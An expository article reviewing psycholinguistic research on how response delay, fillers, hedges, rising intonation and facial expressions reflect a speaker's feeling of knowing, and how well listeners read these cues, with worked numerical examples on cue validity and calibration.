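# Pauses, hedges and tone of voice as signs of whether a speaker knows the answer

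## Knowing, feeling that one knows, and showing it

Some people answer a question at once in a flat, finished tone, while others pause, say "um", add "I think", or let their voice rise at the end as if asking. Psychologists and linguists study these differences as possible signs of whether speakers feel they know the answer, and test how well listeners read those signs. Most of the evidence comes from asking volunteers quiz questions. Related work deals with eyewitnesses and with machines that answer questions.

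Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues (2003), in *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty*, asked twenty people at Tilburg University forty factual questions each and filmed the replies. They hoped to use the results in animated computer characters that could show doubt. One question was who drew the pictures in *Jip en Janneke*, a famous Dutch children's book. The right answer is Fiep Westendorp. One speaker simply gave the name. Another said "uh", got as far as "Westen", stopped for a moment and finished with "dorp". A third paused and asked whether it wasn't Annie M.G. Schmidt, who in fact wrote the text. A fourth had "no idea". A fifth named Westendorp as the writer, wondered about the drawings, and ended with "I don't know".

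A listener who knows nothing about Dutch picture books would probably trust the fluent "Fiep Westendorp" more than the hesitant one, though both are right. The hesitant right answer also sounds much like the hesitant wrong one. The person who gave up at the end had said the right name aloud but attached it to the wrong job. Researchers call a response that offers a solution, right or wrong, an answer, and a response that declines to offer one a non-answer. They distinguish the two because a fast answer can suggest that the speaker knows, while a fast non-answer can suggest the opposite. The memory psychologist Koriat (1995) points out that people asked for the phone number of Woody Allen's parents can say "I have no idea" immediately, without searching their memory.

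Four features of delivery recur in this research. Response latency is the time between the end of the question and the start of the reply. A filler is "uh", "um" or a similar sound. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment, such as "I think" or "I guess". Rising intonation is a high pitch at the end of an utterance. It is part of prosody, which covers the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech apart from the words. The measurements are coarser than the names suggest. Swerts and colleagues marked delay as present or absent and counted "uh", "uhm" and "mm" as one category. They recorded only whether an utterance ended high or low, because they could not consistently tell a real question tone from the tone people use when reading out a list.

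Silent pauses, fillers, repetitions and restarts are all disfluencies, or interruptions in the flow of speech. *To errr is human*, a study of disfluent speech in English, gives a rate of roughly 5 to 10 disfluencies per 100 words in natural conversation, so a twenty-word reply would contain one or two on average, whether or not the speaker knows the answer. The study sorts disfluencies by their surface pattern because their causes are difficult or impossible to determine. A single "um" is therefore weak evidence of anything, so the experiments look for differences in rate across many answers.

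### Measuring the feeling

To test whether delivery reflects what a speaker feels, an experimenter needs to measure the feeling separately from the delivery. Hart (1965) described a way to do this in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*. Participants try to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they fail, they judge whether they would recognise the right answer if they saw it. Their rating of how likely they are to recognise it is called the feeling of knowing, or FOK. They then take a multiple-choice test on the same questions (Pluto, Venus, Earth or Jupiter?), and the experimenter checks whether they recognise the answers they expected to.

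Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and found that their feeling-of-knowing judgements were a relatively accurate indicator of what they had in memory. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) still described his design as the typical way to evaluate a feeling of knowing.

Feeling-of-knowing judgments may be only modestly accurate. In *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984), 32 students answered questions at a computer until each had missed 21. They then saw the missed questions three at a time and picked the one whose answer they thought they were most likely to recognise, then the likelier of the remaining two, until their choices produced a ranking. The ranking agreed with later recognition at a gamma of .29. Gamma uses pairs of questions in which the student ranked one higher and recognised the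 answer to only one. It equals (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of pairs in which the student recognised the answer to the higher-ranked question and D is the number in which they recognised the answer to the lower-ranked one. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. A gamma of .29 means that students recognised the answer to the higher-ranked question in roughly 65 of every 100 such pairs, compared with 50 expected by chance.

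Part of the shortfall comes from the recognition test. With four options, someone who knows nothing still guesses right one time in four. People can also find the right option by ruling out the wrong ones, without recognising it. So Nelson and colleagues tried a test without wrong options. They flashed the correct answer on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, lengthening the flash by a few milliseconds each time, until the student could identify the word. Students needed fewer flashes for answers they had felt they knew, but the relation was weak (a gamma of −.16). Removing the wrong options did not make the feeling look any more accurate, although the flash test may well test memory in a different way.

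In 1993 the psychologists Smith and Clark applied Hart's procedure to spoken replies and asked for a rating on every question, including the ones people had answered. The Tilburg group did the same. This makes the rating easy to misread as confidence in the answer given. The speaker who offered Annie M.G. Schmidt, for example, might rightly doubt that answer and rightly feel sure of recognizing the correct name in a list. The feeling of knowing would then be high and the confidence in "Schmidt" low.

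The Tilburg averages show that speakers can have a strong feeling of knowing even when their answer is wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 6.55 for questions they had answered correctly, 5.29 for those they had answered wrongly and 3.03 for those they had declined. The drop from right to wrong answers is real but modest, and the figure for wrong answers is still well above the middle of the scale. Some of those speakers presumably believed their wrong answers. Others may have known that their answer was poor but expected to recognise the right one in the list. The ratings don't distinguish between these cases.

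The expectation was often sound. The twenty speakers answered 575 of 800 open questions correctly, and 717 of 800 when the questions were multiple-choice. Even if they got all 575 right again, they must have correctly answered at least 142 of the 225 questions they had missed, whereas blind guessing would have yielded about 56. They knew more than they could say when asked. The questions were, on the whole, easy for them, which limits how far the averages apply to harder material.

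### From memory to the listener

Krahmer and Swerts (2005), in *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*, describe question answering as involving at least two components, a search of memory and a process that monitors the search. The speaker's memory may hold all of the answer, part of it or none of it. Monitoring the search gives the speaker a feeling of whether they know the answer, and this feeling, perhaps together with the effort of searching, affects how they deliver their response. From the delivery, a listener or viewer judges how sure the speaker is, or how likely the speaker is to know the answer. The literature calls this rating the feeling of another's knowing (FOAK).

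Any of these steps can fail while the others work. A speaker can be sure but mistaken, or unsure but practised at hiding it. A listener can miss a hesitation, or hear it and attribute it to a stammer.

Cue validity is how strongly a feature of delivery is related to what the speaker feels or knows, and cue use is how strongly that feature affects the listener's judgement. Researchers estimate validity by comparing, say, the ratings that speakers gave after slow replies with those they gave after quick ones. They estimate use by playing the replies to other people and checking whether they rate slow replies lower. Swerts and colleagues argue that a prosodic feature has a proven function only if it matters to both speaker and listener, and they complain that earlier studies often examined only the speaker.

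Feeling confident and being right are different things, and a cue can be a valid sign of one but nearly useless as a sign of the other. Suppose pausing correlates at −.5 with the speaker's confidence, and confidence correlates at .5 with being right. If the relations are linear and pausing has no other connection with correctness, pausing correlates with correctness at −.25, the product of the two. A listener who judges the speaker's confidence fairly well would then still be poor at judging whether the answer is true. There may be another connection, since right answers could come to mind faster than wrong ones regardless of how the speaker feels about them. So a cue's validity for correctness has to be measured separately from its validity for confidence.

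### What a filler is worth

An invented example shows how much a cue of moderate validity can do for a listener. Suppose that 80 per cent of a group's answers are right, and that fillers occur in 15 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a filler | 12 | 8 | 20 | 60% |
| Without a filler | 68 | 12 | 80 | 85% |
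| All answers | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |

A listener who hears a filler should lower their estimate that the answer is right from 80 per cent to 60, and one who hears none should raise it to 85. Odds give the same result. The odds of a right answer start at 4 to 1, and a filler multiplies them by .15/.40, which gives 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent.

Fillers are well over twice as common in the wrong answers here as in the right ones, but most answers with a filler are still right. A listener who rejected every answer containing an "um" would lose twelve right answers along with eight wrong ones, and would still accept the other twelve wrong answers, which have no filler. The overall share of right answers matters as much as whether a particular answer contains a filler. On a harder quiz, with only half the answers right and the same filler rates for right and wrong answers, an answer with a filler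 would be right about 27 per cent of the time and one without it about 59 per cent.

Now suppose fillers were equally common in right and wrong answers, at 20 per cent of each. Sixteen right answers and four wrong ones would contain a filler, so an answer with a filler would still have an 80 per cent chance of being right, and so would an answer without one. The same would hold if nobody ever used a filler, or if everybody always did, because fillers are informative only when their rate differs between right and wrong answers.

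The percentages that people attach to answers, their own or someone else's, can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, so about 60 in 100 of the answers given 60 per cent should be right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. In the table's example, a listener who says "80 per cent" every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. One who says 60 after a filler and 85 otherwise has good calibration and some discrimination. One who says 90 after a filler and 99 otherwise discriminates equally well but is badly overconfident about all the answers. Gamma, the measure that Nelson and colleagues used, depends only on rankings, so it measures discrimination but not calibration.

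### Symptom, signal and honest signal

The reason fillers are more common in wrong answers doesn't affect that arithmetic, but it does matter when a speaker has something to gain by sounding sure.

A feature of delivery may be a symptom, a by-product of mental work that the speaker does not mean as a message. Response time in the experiment by Nelson and colleagues looks like one. Their students typed, so they had no conversational partner to keep informed. Still, the stronger the feeling of knowing, the longer they searched before giving up. (The pattern held for questions they left blank. Where they typed a wrong guess instead, it vanished or reversed.)

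Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, define a signal as "an action by which one person means something for another". Clearing one's throat at a party to mean "why don't you introduce me to your friend?" is a signal in this sense, while coughing because of a cold is a symptom. Psychologists disagree about whether "um" is more like a symptom or a signal. Clark and Fox Tree consider it an English word, and they prefer the label "filler" to the older "filled pause" partly because the older term assumes that it isn't a word.

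Biologists distinguish signals from cues differently, without reference to meaning or intention. For Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, a cue is a trait that did not evolve to convey information, though others may learn something from it, and many signals presumably began as cues. Psychologists use "cue" more loosely, for anything a listener might go by. The biologists' main puzzle is why displays that win mates or food stay honest, when poor-quality animals might be expected to fake them until others stopped paying attention.

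One answer is that some displays cannot be faked, because a physical constraint ties them to the quality they reveal. The biologist Maynard Smith called these index signals, as Penn and Számadó (2019) recount in *The Handicap Principle*. Another answer is that faking is possible but does the faker too much harm. Biernaskie and colleagues illustrate this with a bird's tail. Suppose the best tail length for flying increases with the male's quality. A weak male who grows a tail as long as a strong male's then departs further from his own best length than the strong male does, so the same display harms him more. If that harm is great enough, the strong male need not exaggerate his tail much.

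For decades the most popular account of honest signalling was the handicap principle of the biologist Amotz Zahavi, who argued from 1975 onwards that signals must be costly to be reliable. Penn and Számadó want biology to drop the idea, while Biernaskie and colleagues keep "handicap" as a name for the costly end of a continuum. They agree on the point that matters for speech, which is that honest signallers need not bear a high cost as long as dishonest ones would. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) goes further and shows mathematically that an honest signal can have no cost, or even benefit the sender apart from any response to it, and still be stable.

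An honest signal is a display that stays informative because it is hard to fake or because faking it has bad consequences for the faker. Whether the speaker intends the display is a separate question. When someone who is guessing says "I'm certain", the signal is deliberate and dishonest. A long pause that the speaker would have preferred to hide is a symptom, and it stays informative as long as speakers cannot suppress it. A quick, fluent, correct answer to an unexpected question is nearly impossible to fake, because the speaker needs to know the answer to give it. But a listener who can't check the answer can judge only its speed and fluency, and a speaker can say a wrong name as quickly and fluently as a right one, unless the prospect of being caught deters them.

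## How speakers answer when they are unsure

Smith and Clark published their experiment in 1993 as *On the course of answering questions*. In one-to-one conversations, a questioner asked each of 25 students 40 factual questions. The students then rated their feeling of knowing for each question and took a recognition test, as in Hart's procedure. When asked in which sport the Stanley Cup is awarded, one student waited 1.4 seconds, said "um", waited another second and said "hockey". Clark and Fox Tree quote this answer in their study of fillers, which drew on the experiment.

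The right answers were all single words, which makes the pauses easier to interpret. In ordinary talk, people hesitate for many reasons unrelated to whether they know something. In one of the British conversations that Clark and Fox Tree analysed, a guest called Connie was offered vermouth, whisky or wine and replied "uh, oh dear" because she was making up her mind. People also hesitate while they work out how to build a sentence. A student answering "hockey" had no sentence to build, so one who paused first was probably searching memory, or had found the word and was deciding whether to risk saying it.

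When students had a weaker feeling of knowing, they answered more slowly. They were also more likely to end on a rising tone, hedge with "I guess" or "I think", say "uh" or "um", and talk to themselves or make some other face-saving comment. When they gave no answer, students with a weaker feeling of knowing replied more quickly and tended to say "I don't know" rather than "I can't remember". On average, answers without a filler began 2.23 seconds after the end of the question, those with "uh" after 2.65 seconds and those with "um" after 8.83 seconds. These averages link fillers to delay but don't directly link them to the feeling of knowing.

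One reply can contain several of these features. In another of the British recordings, a man called Burton was asked what rates he paid for some work. He said "um", "well" and "uh", and left a long silence. He then apologised, said "I ought to know this", and answered, "I think it's about one fifty an hour". A listener shouldn't count the silence, the fillers and the "I think" as separate pieces of evidence, because a single difficult search for the answer may have produced them all.

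### Slow answers and quick refusals

Delay has opposite meanings in answers and non-answers. Suppose the question is who wrote *Faust*, which Krahmer and Swerts asked adults in the Netherlands. Typical replies might run like this:

| | Strong feeling of knowing | Weak feeling of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Quick: "Goethe." | Slow: "Um … Goethe?" |
| Non-answer | Slow: "Oh … I can't remember." | Quick: "I don't know." |

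A slow answer and a slow "I don't know" both follow a long search. The speaker who answers has come up with a name that may not be right. The speaker who doesn't is convinced they know the name, so they keep searching and give up reluctantly. Someone who has never heard of *Faust* has nothing to search for and can say "I don't know" at once. Swerts and colleagues, whose Dutch replication produced the same reversal, also suggest that doubtful answers resemble reluctant non-answers because both reflect a search for a word.

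The reversal doesn't seem to depend on an audience, since Nelson and colleagues found a similar contrast between blank responses and wrong guesses when students typed their answers. The difference in timing probably comes from searching for the answer.

Pooling answers with non-answers can hide the link between how long a speaker takes to reply and how strongly they feel they know the answer. In a hypothetical set of 100 replies, the speaker has a strong feeling of knowing for 60. Fifty of those are answers that take 2 seconds each, and ten are non-answers that take 8. The other 40 replies, with a weak feeling of knowing, are ten answers that take 6 seconds each and 30 non-answers that take 2. The average delay is 3 seconds in both groups, so delay seems unrelated to the feeling of knowing, even though a stronger feeling goes with faster answers and slower non-answers.

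A listener can't tell what a pause means until the speaker breaks it. After four seconds of silence, a doubtful "Goethe?" should make the speaker seem less sure of knowing the answer, while "I can't remember" should make the speaker seem more sure than an instant refusal would. The wording also helps, since "I can't remember" implies that the speaker once knew.

### Where the feeling comes from

People who fail to find an answer need some reason to keep looking. In *Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge*, Koriat (1995) thinks they have no direct access to whether the answer is in memory, and must work out whether they know it from whatever comes to mind when they try to remember it. He rejects what he calls the trace-access view, in which a special mechanism detects the answer in memory before the person tries to retrieve it, and so gives them a reason to search.

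Koriat (1994) starts from the observation that people know far more than they can retrieve at any one moment, and that someone who can't retrieve a name can often still recall something about it, which may be its first letter, its rough length, or where they last heard it. Schacter and Worling (1985), in *Attribute Information and the Feeling-of-Knowing*, tested whether these partial memories are connected with the feeling of knowing. Their participants identified attributes of a missing item more accurately when they felt they would recognise it than when they felt they wouldn't. That result fits Koriat's account, but it doesn't rule out a detector, since an item that leaves more traces might also be easier to detect.

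Koriat set out his accessibility model in *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993), where he describes the feeling of knowing as "parasitic on the processes involved in attempting to retrieve the target". When a person tries to remember the author of *Faust*, for example, the feeling is stronger the more details come to mind and the more easily they come. In the model, as Thomas and colleagues (2012) summarise it, the accuracy of these details does not directly influence the judgement, so wrong details count as well as right ones. Accuracy could hardly have a direct influence, because people would discard any details they could tell were wrong.

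If Koriat is right, response latency carries information about the feeling of knowing because both come from the same attempt to remember. When "Goethe" arrives at once, the speaker replies quickly and feels sure. When related facts come to mind (a German, a pact with the devil, a name starting with G) but the name does not, the speaker has a strong feeling of knowing and a reason to continue, so a non-answer comes late. When nothing comes to mind, the feeling is weak and the speaker has little reason to continue, so a non-answer comes sooner. A speaker who gives a weak answer has presumably tried several possibilities and settled for one that came with difficulty, and the difficulty itself lowers the feeling.

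The quickest refusals may come before any real search. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that people first react to how familiar the question seems. If it is familiar enough, they search for the answer, and what they retrieve then affects their feeling of knowing. Someone who doesn't recognize the word "Faust" would stop before searching. The proposal fits less neatly with Koriat's example of the phone number of Woody Allen's parents, since most people know who Woody Allen is. They can probably reason that they never had occasion to learn the number.

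The students in Smith and Clark's experiment rated their feeling of knowing after they had replied, so a student who remembered struggling over the Stanley Cup might have given a low rating because of the struggle. That would be a flaw on the trace-access view, because the rating is supposed to reveal what the detector found beforehand. In Koriat's view, judging by the struggle is roughly how the feeling works. On either view, the results don't show that a weak feeling causes a slow answer, because a difficult search could cause both.

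### Quick and wrong

The two theories differ most clearly over questions that bring wrong answers to mind. If the feeling of knowing came from a detector that responded to the right answer, wrong answers would not increase it. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) therefore sorted general-knowledge questions by accessibility, which is how strongly a question tends to prompt people to offer an answer, and by output-bound accuracy, which is the share of the offered answers that are right. He found that the feeling of knowing increased with accessibility, whether or not people could recognise the right answer. This is good evidence for his account and hard to explain with a detector.

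Invented numbers can show the difference between accessibility and accuracy. Suppose 80 out of 100 people offer an answer to each of two questions. On the first, 90 per cent of the answers are right, so 72 people are right and 8 are wrong. On the second, only 25 per cent are right, so 20 people are right and 60 are wrong. Accessibility is the same for both, so people should feel about equally sure of knowing each answer. The capital of Australia is plausibly a real example of the second kind of question. "Sydney" comes quickly to many people who have heard far more about Sydney than about Canberra, and they may say it without an "um" or a hedge.

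The feeling of knowing is useful as long as most of what comes to mind is right. Of the answers the Tilburg speakers gave, 82 per cent were correct, so on questions like those, an answer that comes easily is probably right. If a quizmaster asked the same speakers only questions like "What is the capital of Australia?", where Sydney comes to mind easily but is wrong, most of their quick answers could be wrong.

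The forty questions are a sample too, so the choice of questions matters as much as the choice of people. Clark himself had criticised psychologists in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) for treating a handful of words or sentences as if they stood for the whole language.

Differences between questions can also make delay look more useful than it is. Suppose everyone answers an easy question after one second and 95 per cent get it right, while everyone answers a hard question after five seconds and half get it right. Across the two questions, slow answers are wrong more often. But because everyone takes equally long on the same question, the delay doesn't show who is right, and a listener who already knows which question is hard learns nothing from it.

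Smith and Clark related the students' delivery to their feeling of knowing, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether the answers were correct. To find out how well a pause predicts a wrong answer, an experimenter has to compare the pauses before right and wrong answers, preferably to the same questions.

### Why speakers let doubt show

A difficult search for the answer may explain a pause, but it doesn't explain why anybody adds "I think". Smith and Clark offered two reasons, which Swerts and colleagues summarise. One is honesty about how sure the speaker is. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, which includes not saying what they believe to be false (the maxim of quality). A student who is half guessing but answers "hockey" flatly misleads the questioner by sounding sure, even if the answer turns out to be right. The maxim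 also has a second part, against saying things for which one lacks adequate evidence. This fits the case better, because a guesser does not believe the guess to be false.

The other reason for hedging is to save face, since a speaker who sounded doubtful looks less foolish if the answer is wrong. But a hedged right answer presumably earns less admiration than a confident one. Suppose that a confident answer gains the speaker 3 points of esteem if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, while a hedged one gains 2 or loses 1. If the chance of being right is p, the confident answer is worth 3p − 3(1 − p) on average, or 6p − 3, and the hedged one 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. Hedging is therefore better whenever p is below two thirds. A speaker who cares only about looking good would hedge doubtful answers and give the others confidently, as an honest speaker would.

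That calculation depends on the questioner finding out whether the answer is right, as the students could assume would happen in a quiz. If the listener will never check, there is no penalty for giving a wrong answer without hedging, so honesty is the only one of the two reasons a guesser still has to hedge.

Smith and Clark's results can't separate the two motives because all the students answered in similar settings. An experimenter could try to separate them by varying how embarrassing a mistake would be. If people hedge mainly to save face, they should hedge more when a respected expert is asking, even when they are equally confident.

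Face-saving seems the better explanation for some of the comments. Burton's "I ought to know this" gives no information about the rate he pays. But as Clark and Fox Tree point out, people are expected to answer questions promptly, and Burton was failing to. His remark explains the delay and prepares the questioner for a possible mistake. "I can't remember" also flatters the speaker, because it implies that they once knew the answer, and anyone can say it, whether or not they did. Still, the students tended to say it when they had a stronger feeling of knowing, so it was more than a polite excuse. Whether speakers are being honest or saving face, a hedge or rising tone helps only if the questioner hears it as a sign of doubt.

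## Whether listeners can tell

A listener has only what the speaker says and does to go on, while the speaker also knows what came to mind and went unsaid. In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) tested how much difference this makes. They asked 106 people, the targets, to answer general-information questions. Each target then predicted which of the missed questions they would be most likely to get right on a multiple-choice test, and took the test. Two other people also made predictions about each target: an observer, who had watched the target try to answer, and a judge, who knew virtually nothing about the target.

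The targets predicted their own results best, followed by the observers and then the judges. So watching someone fail to answer reveals something about what they know, though less than the person can tell themselves.

The judges may have used general knowledge about which questions are easier. Anyone can predict, for example, that more people will recognise the capital of France than that of Burkina Faso. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, had already separated this general knowledge from what is peculiar to the individual by comparing people's own feeling of knowing with other people's and with the difficulty of the question. In the 1993 experiment, the judges' accuracy shows how well someone can do without information about the target, and the gap between judges and observers shows what watching adds.

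Not all of that gap comes from delivery. The observers' predictions were related to three things they could see: whether the target gave a wrong answer or none, how long the target took before giving none, and how plausible the wrong answers were. Only the second concerns timing. The third depends on content, and observers need to know something about the subject to use it. Someone who attributes *Faust* to Schiller, another German playwright of Goethe's time, is presumably closer to the right answer than someone who attributes it to Dickens, but an observer who has never heard of Schiller can't tell. The observers may also have learned from watching which subjects a target was good at.

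The targets' own predictions were related to the same three cues. That fits Koriat's view that people work out what they know from how their search for the answer went. On his account, the targets could have beaten the observers without any direct access to the missing answer. For example, a target who remembers but doesn't mention that the name starts with G has a clue that the observer lacks.

Listeners could not have done very well, though, if the speakers' own feeling of knowing was no better than that of the students in the 1984 experiment by Nelson and colleagues, who put the right question first in only about 65 of every 100 pairs.

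### Rating a stranger's reply

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, asked how people interpret the sound of a single reply, whereas Jameson's observers had predicted a test result. Their first experiment repeated Smith and Clark's, in which students with a weaker feeling of knowing had answered more slowly and used more fillers. Their second experiment used recordings of spontaneous replies from the first, in which the speakers had rated their own feeling of knowing.

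In the second experiment, listeners heard these recordings and gave feeling-of-another's-knowing (FOAK) ratings. They gave lower ratings to answers that came after a longer delay and to answers with rising intonation. But they gave higher ratings to non-answers, such as "I don't know", that came after a longer delay.

This reversal suggests that listeners took the delay as a sign that the speaker was searching for an answer, and interpreted the search by whether it produced one. If they had simply thought slow speakers less clever, or found the waiting tiresome, they should have marked down slow non-answers as well. Speakers' own ratings show the same reversal, so listeners at least interpreted delay in the right direction for both answers and non-answers.

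### Why the recordings had to be edited

Spontaneous replies can't show which feature a listener is responding to, because the features tend to occur together. Clark and Fox Tree examined about 19,200 pauses in recordings of British conversation. In the middle of a stretch of speech with a single intonation contour, speakers said "uh" or "um" before 8.5 per cent of the short pauses and 30.7 per cent of the long ones. People who paused more also used more fillers. A listener who gives an answer with an "um" a low rating may therefore be reacting to the pause.

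Some invented figures show how misleading this can be. Imagine listeners who ignore fillers completely and rate every quick answer 6 and every slow one 4. They hear 50 answers with a filler, of which 40 are slow, and 50 without, of which 10 are slow:

| | Slow (rated 4) | Quick (rated 6) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a filler | 40 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Without a filler | 10 | 40 | 5.6 |

The answers with fillers score 1.2 points lower, though the fillers had no effect on anybody. A researcher could try to fix this by comparing slow answers only with other slow answers. But the recordings would still differ in the speaker, the word and the tone of voice. They might also differ in whether the answer was right, and a listener who knew the question and its answer might take that into account.

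Editing solves the problem by changing one feature of a recording and leaving the rest alone. In their third experiment, Brennan and Williams edited replies so that the same kind of response came after either one second or five. Listeners rated answers higher after the shorter delay and non-answers higher after the longer one. Since the experimenters had set the delay themselves, it must have caused the difference.

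They also compared fillers with silent pauses. Deleting an "um" would also shorten the delay, so the useful comparison is between a pause containing a filler and a silent pause of the same length. Clark and Fox Tree describe the pauses in this experiment as equivalent. Listeners rated answers lower after a filler than after silence, and non-answers higher. So a filler shifts listeners' judgement in the same direction as a longer delay would, beyond the effect of the time it takes to say. Whether the filler was "uh" or "um" made no detectable difference.

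The edited recordings show that listeners can use delay and fillers, but they are weaker evidence of how much listeners rely on these cues in ordinary conversation. Five seconds is a long time to wait for one word, and listeners who respond to the difference between one second and five might not notice the difference between one second and one and a half. Editing can also produce odd combinations, such as a brisk, confident "Goethe" after a long silence. And people who rate a long series of short replies have little else to attend to.

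Listeners' judgments also depend on what the experimenter asks. In an experiment by Christenfeld (1995) that Clark and Fox Tree describe, listeners thought speakers sounded more relaxed with their natural "uh"s and "um"s than with silent pauses in their place. A speaker can be relaxed without knowing the answer, so fillers can make a speaker seem more at ease than silence does, but less sure of an answer. After an "I don't know", they also make the speaker seem more likely to know the answer.

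Synthetic speech gives experimenters still more control. *Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults* describes a pilot study by Bellinghausen and colleagues in which 28 students in Germany rated how certain synthetic answers sounded when pause, hesitation and intonation were varied. Hesitation and intonation had clearer effects than pause, though a longer pause or a gentler rise in pitch could have changed that ranking. The more general finding was that answers sounded less certain the more of these cues they contained.

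Adding cues together can mislead a listener when one difficult search produced them all, as perhaps happened in Burton's reply about his rates. In the invented quiz, a filler cut the chance of a right answer from 80 per cent to 60. If the speakers who say "um" are exactly the ones who pause, the pause adds no information and the chance is still 60 per cent. A listener who treated the pause as separate evidence of the same strength would multiply the odds by .15/.40 a second time and arrive at 36 per cent. It is hard to tell from synthetic speech alone whether listeners make this mistake, because the experimenter decides which cues go together.

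### Accurate about what?

Later papers cite Brennan and Williams as showing that listeners can estimate a speaker's certainty adequately. Such a claim could be checked against the speaker's own rating, the speaker's performance on a recognition test, or whether the spoken answer is right. Jameson and colleagues used the recognition test. Brennan and Williams draw a conclusion about the speaker's state of knowledge as the speaker displays it, so the speaker's own rating is the relevant standard for their claim. Neither result shows that listeners can tell right answers from wrong ones. Jameson's experiment couldn't have shown this, because the predictions covered only questions that the speaker had already failed to answer.

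Brennan and Williams's third experiment measures how listeners use cues, but not their accuracy by any of these standards. It uses edited replies, and once an experimenter has replaced a speaker's delay with a five-second one, the delay no longer reflects how the speaker felt. Evidence of accuracy has to come from the spontaneous replies.

There, the directions match for both answers and non-answers. This is good evidence that listeners judge how speakers feel better than chance, but the relation could be strong or weak. If delay were the only link between the two sets of ratings, and all the relations were linear, the correlation between them would be the product of cue validity (delay's correlation with the speaker's rating) and cue use (its correlation with the listener's rating). With hypothetical values of −.5 and −.6, the two ratings would correlate at .30. Even a listener who relied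 on delay alone, with perfect consistency, would reach only .50, and a higher correlation would require other cues. Brennan and Williams's listeners had only the sound of the reply, whereas Swerts and colleagues found that visible features of delivery also varied with the speaker's feeling of knowing.

Figures for listeners' accuracy can be inflated for at least two reasons. One is the pooling of answers with non-answers. The Tilburg speakers' average feeling of knowing was about 6.3 out of 7 for questions they answered and 3.03 for those they declined. Someone reading a typed transcript could therefore match the speakers' ratings rather well by rating every answer 6 and every "I don't know" 3. To find out whether delivery helps, researchers have to look at answers and non-answers separately, as Brennan and Williams did when they analysed the cues.

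The other is averaging, which partly cancels the errors of erratic individual listeners. If twenty listeners' ratings each correlate at .3 with the speaker's and at .3 with one another's, their average correlates with the speaker's at about .52. That figure describes the panel of twenty together, and one person listening to one reply would still be at .3.

A correlation, like gamma, is also not affected by the level of the ratings, so a listener who rates every answer two points too low can still score perfectly. The level matters when a listener has to decide whether to act on an answer or look it up.

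### Using doubt without being asked

Asking listeners to rate a speaker's knowledge draws their attention to it. Barr used a less direct method in *Trouble in Mind*. Participants learned made-up names for groups of colours, such as "riallo" and "donlon", from recordings of a speaker they believed to be a trained expert. Some colours were typical of their group and others were marginal. In half of the study blocks, the speaker sounded sure about the typical colours and hesitant about the marginal ones. In the other half, the speaker's certainty didn't fit the groups. After each block, participants tried to sort the colours themselves, and they repeated the cycle until they could sort them well enough.

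They needed 1.4 blocks on average when the speaker's certainty fitted the groups and 1.9 when it didn't. So they seem not only to have noticed the speaker's doubt but to have used it to learn something about the colours. The evidence is thin, however. Barr calls the data preliminary, only twelve people took part, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .06).

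The comparison also lacks a neutral condition, in which the speaker names every colour in the same even tone, so it's unclear whether fitting hesitations helped people learn or misplaced ones hindered them. If misplaced hesitations hindered them, the participants would have done better to ignore the speaker's tone in those blocks, but they couldn't have known that in advance.

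## Faces, gestures and children

The listeners in Brennan and Williams's experiments could hear the speakers but not see them. In face-to-face conversation, a person who can't recall a name may also look away or pull a face. Swerts and colleagues cite an older description of the "thinking face", in which someone who is expected to answer turns away with a distant look. The look shows that the person is searching for a word, which explains why they have stopped talking.

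The Tilburg group filmed their twenty speakers from the front to find out whether faces vary with the feeling of knowing. The experimenter sat behind a screen so that speakers couldn't tell from a nod or a frown whether they were right, but they knew that the experimenter could see them through the camera. A prize for the most correct answers encouraged them to guess. Coders then coded all 800 replies without using the speakers' ratings. Besides the features of the voice, they noted whether the speaker moved an eyebrow, smiled or made what the researchers call a "funny face", typically with the lips pressed, stretched or turned down and the eyes wide.

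Krahmer and Swerts put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them speaker by speaker, so that one person with many "um"s couldn't dominate the result. For answers, leaving out non-answers, the average feeling of knowing was:

| Feature | With the feature | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.81 | 0.93 | −0.12 |
| Delay | 0.75 | 0.93 | −0.18 |
| High intonation at the end | 0.84 | 0.91 | −0.07 |
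| Eyebrow movement | 0.83 | 0.92 | −0.09 |
| Odd facial expression | 0.68 | 0.91 | −0.23 |
| Smile | 0.81 | 0.91 | −0.10 |

The difference is largest for the odd expressions, but only ten of the twenty speakers contributed to it, presumably because the others never made such a face while answering. All twenty contributed to the figure for delay, so delay is probably the more useful sign. The difference for smiles varied so much from speaker to speaker that it could be due to chance. Swerts and colleagues suggest this is because people smile both when they are delighted to know an answer and when they are ashamed of not knowing an easy one.

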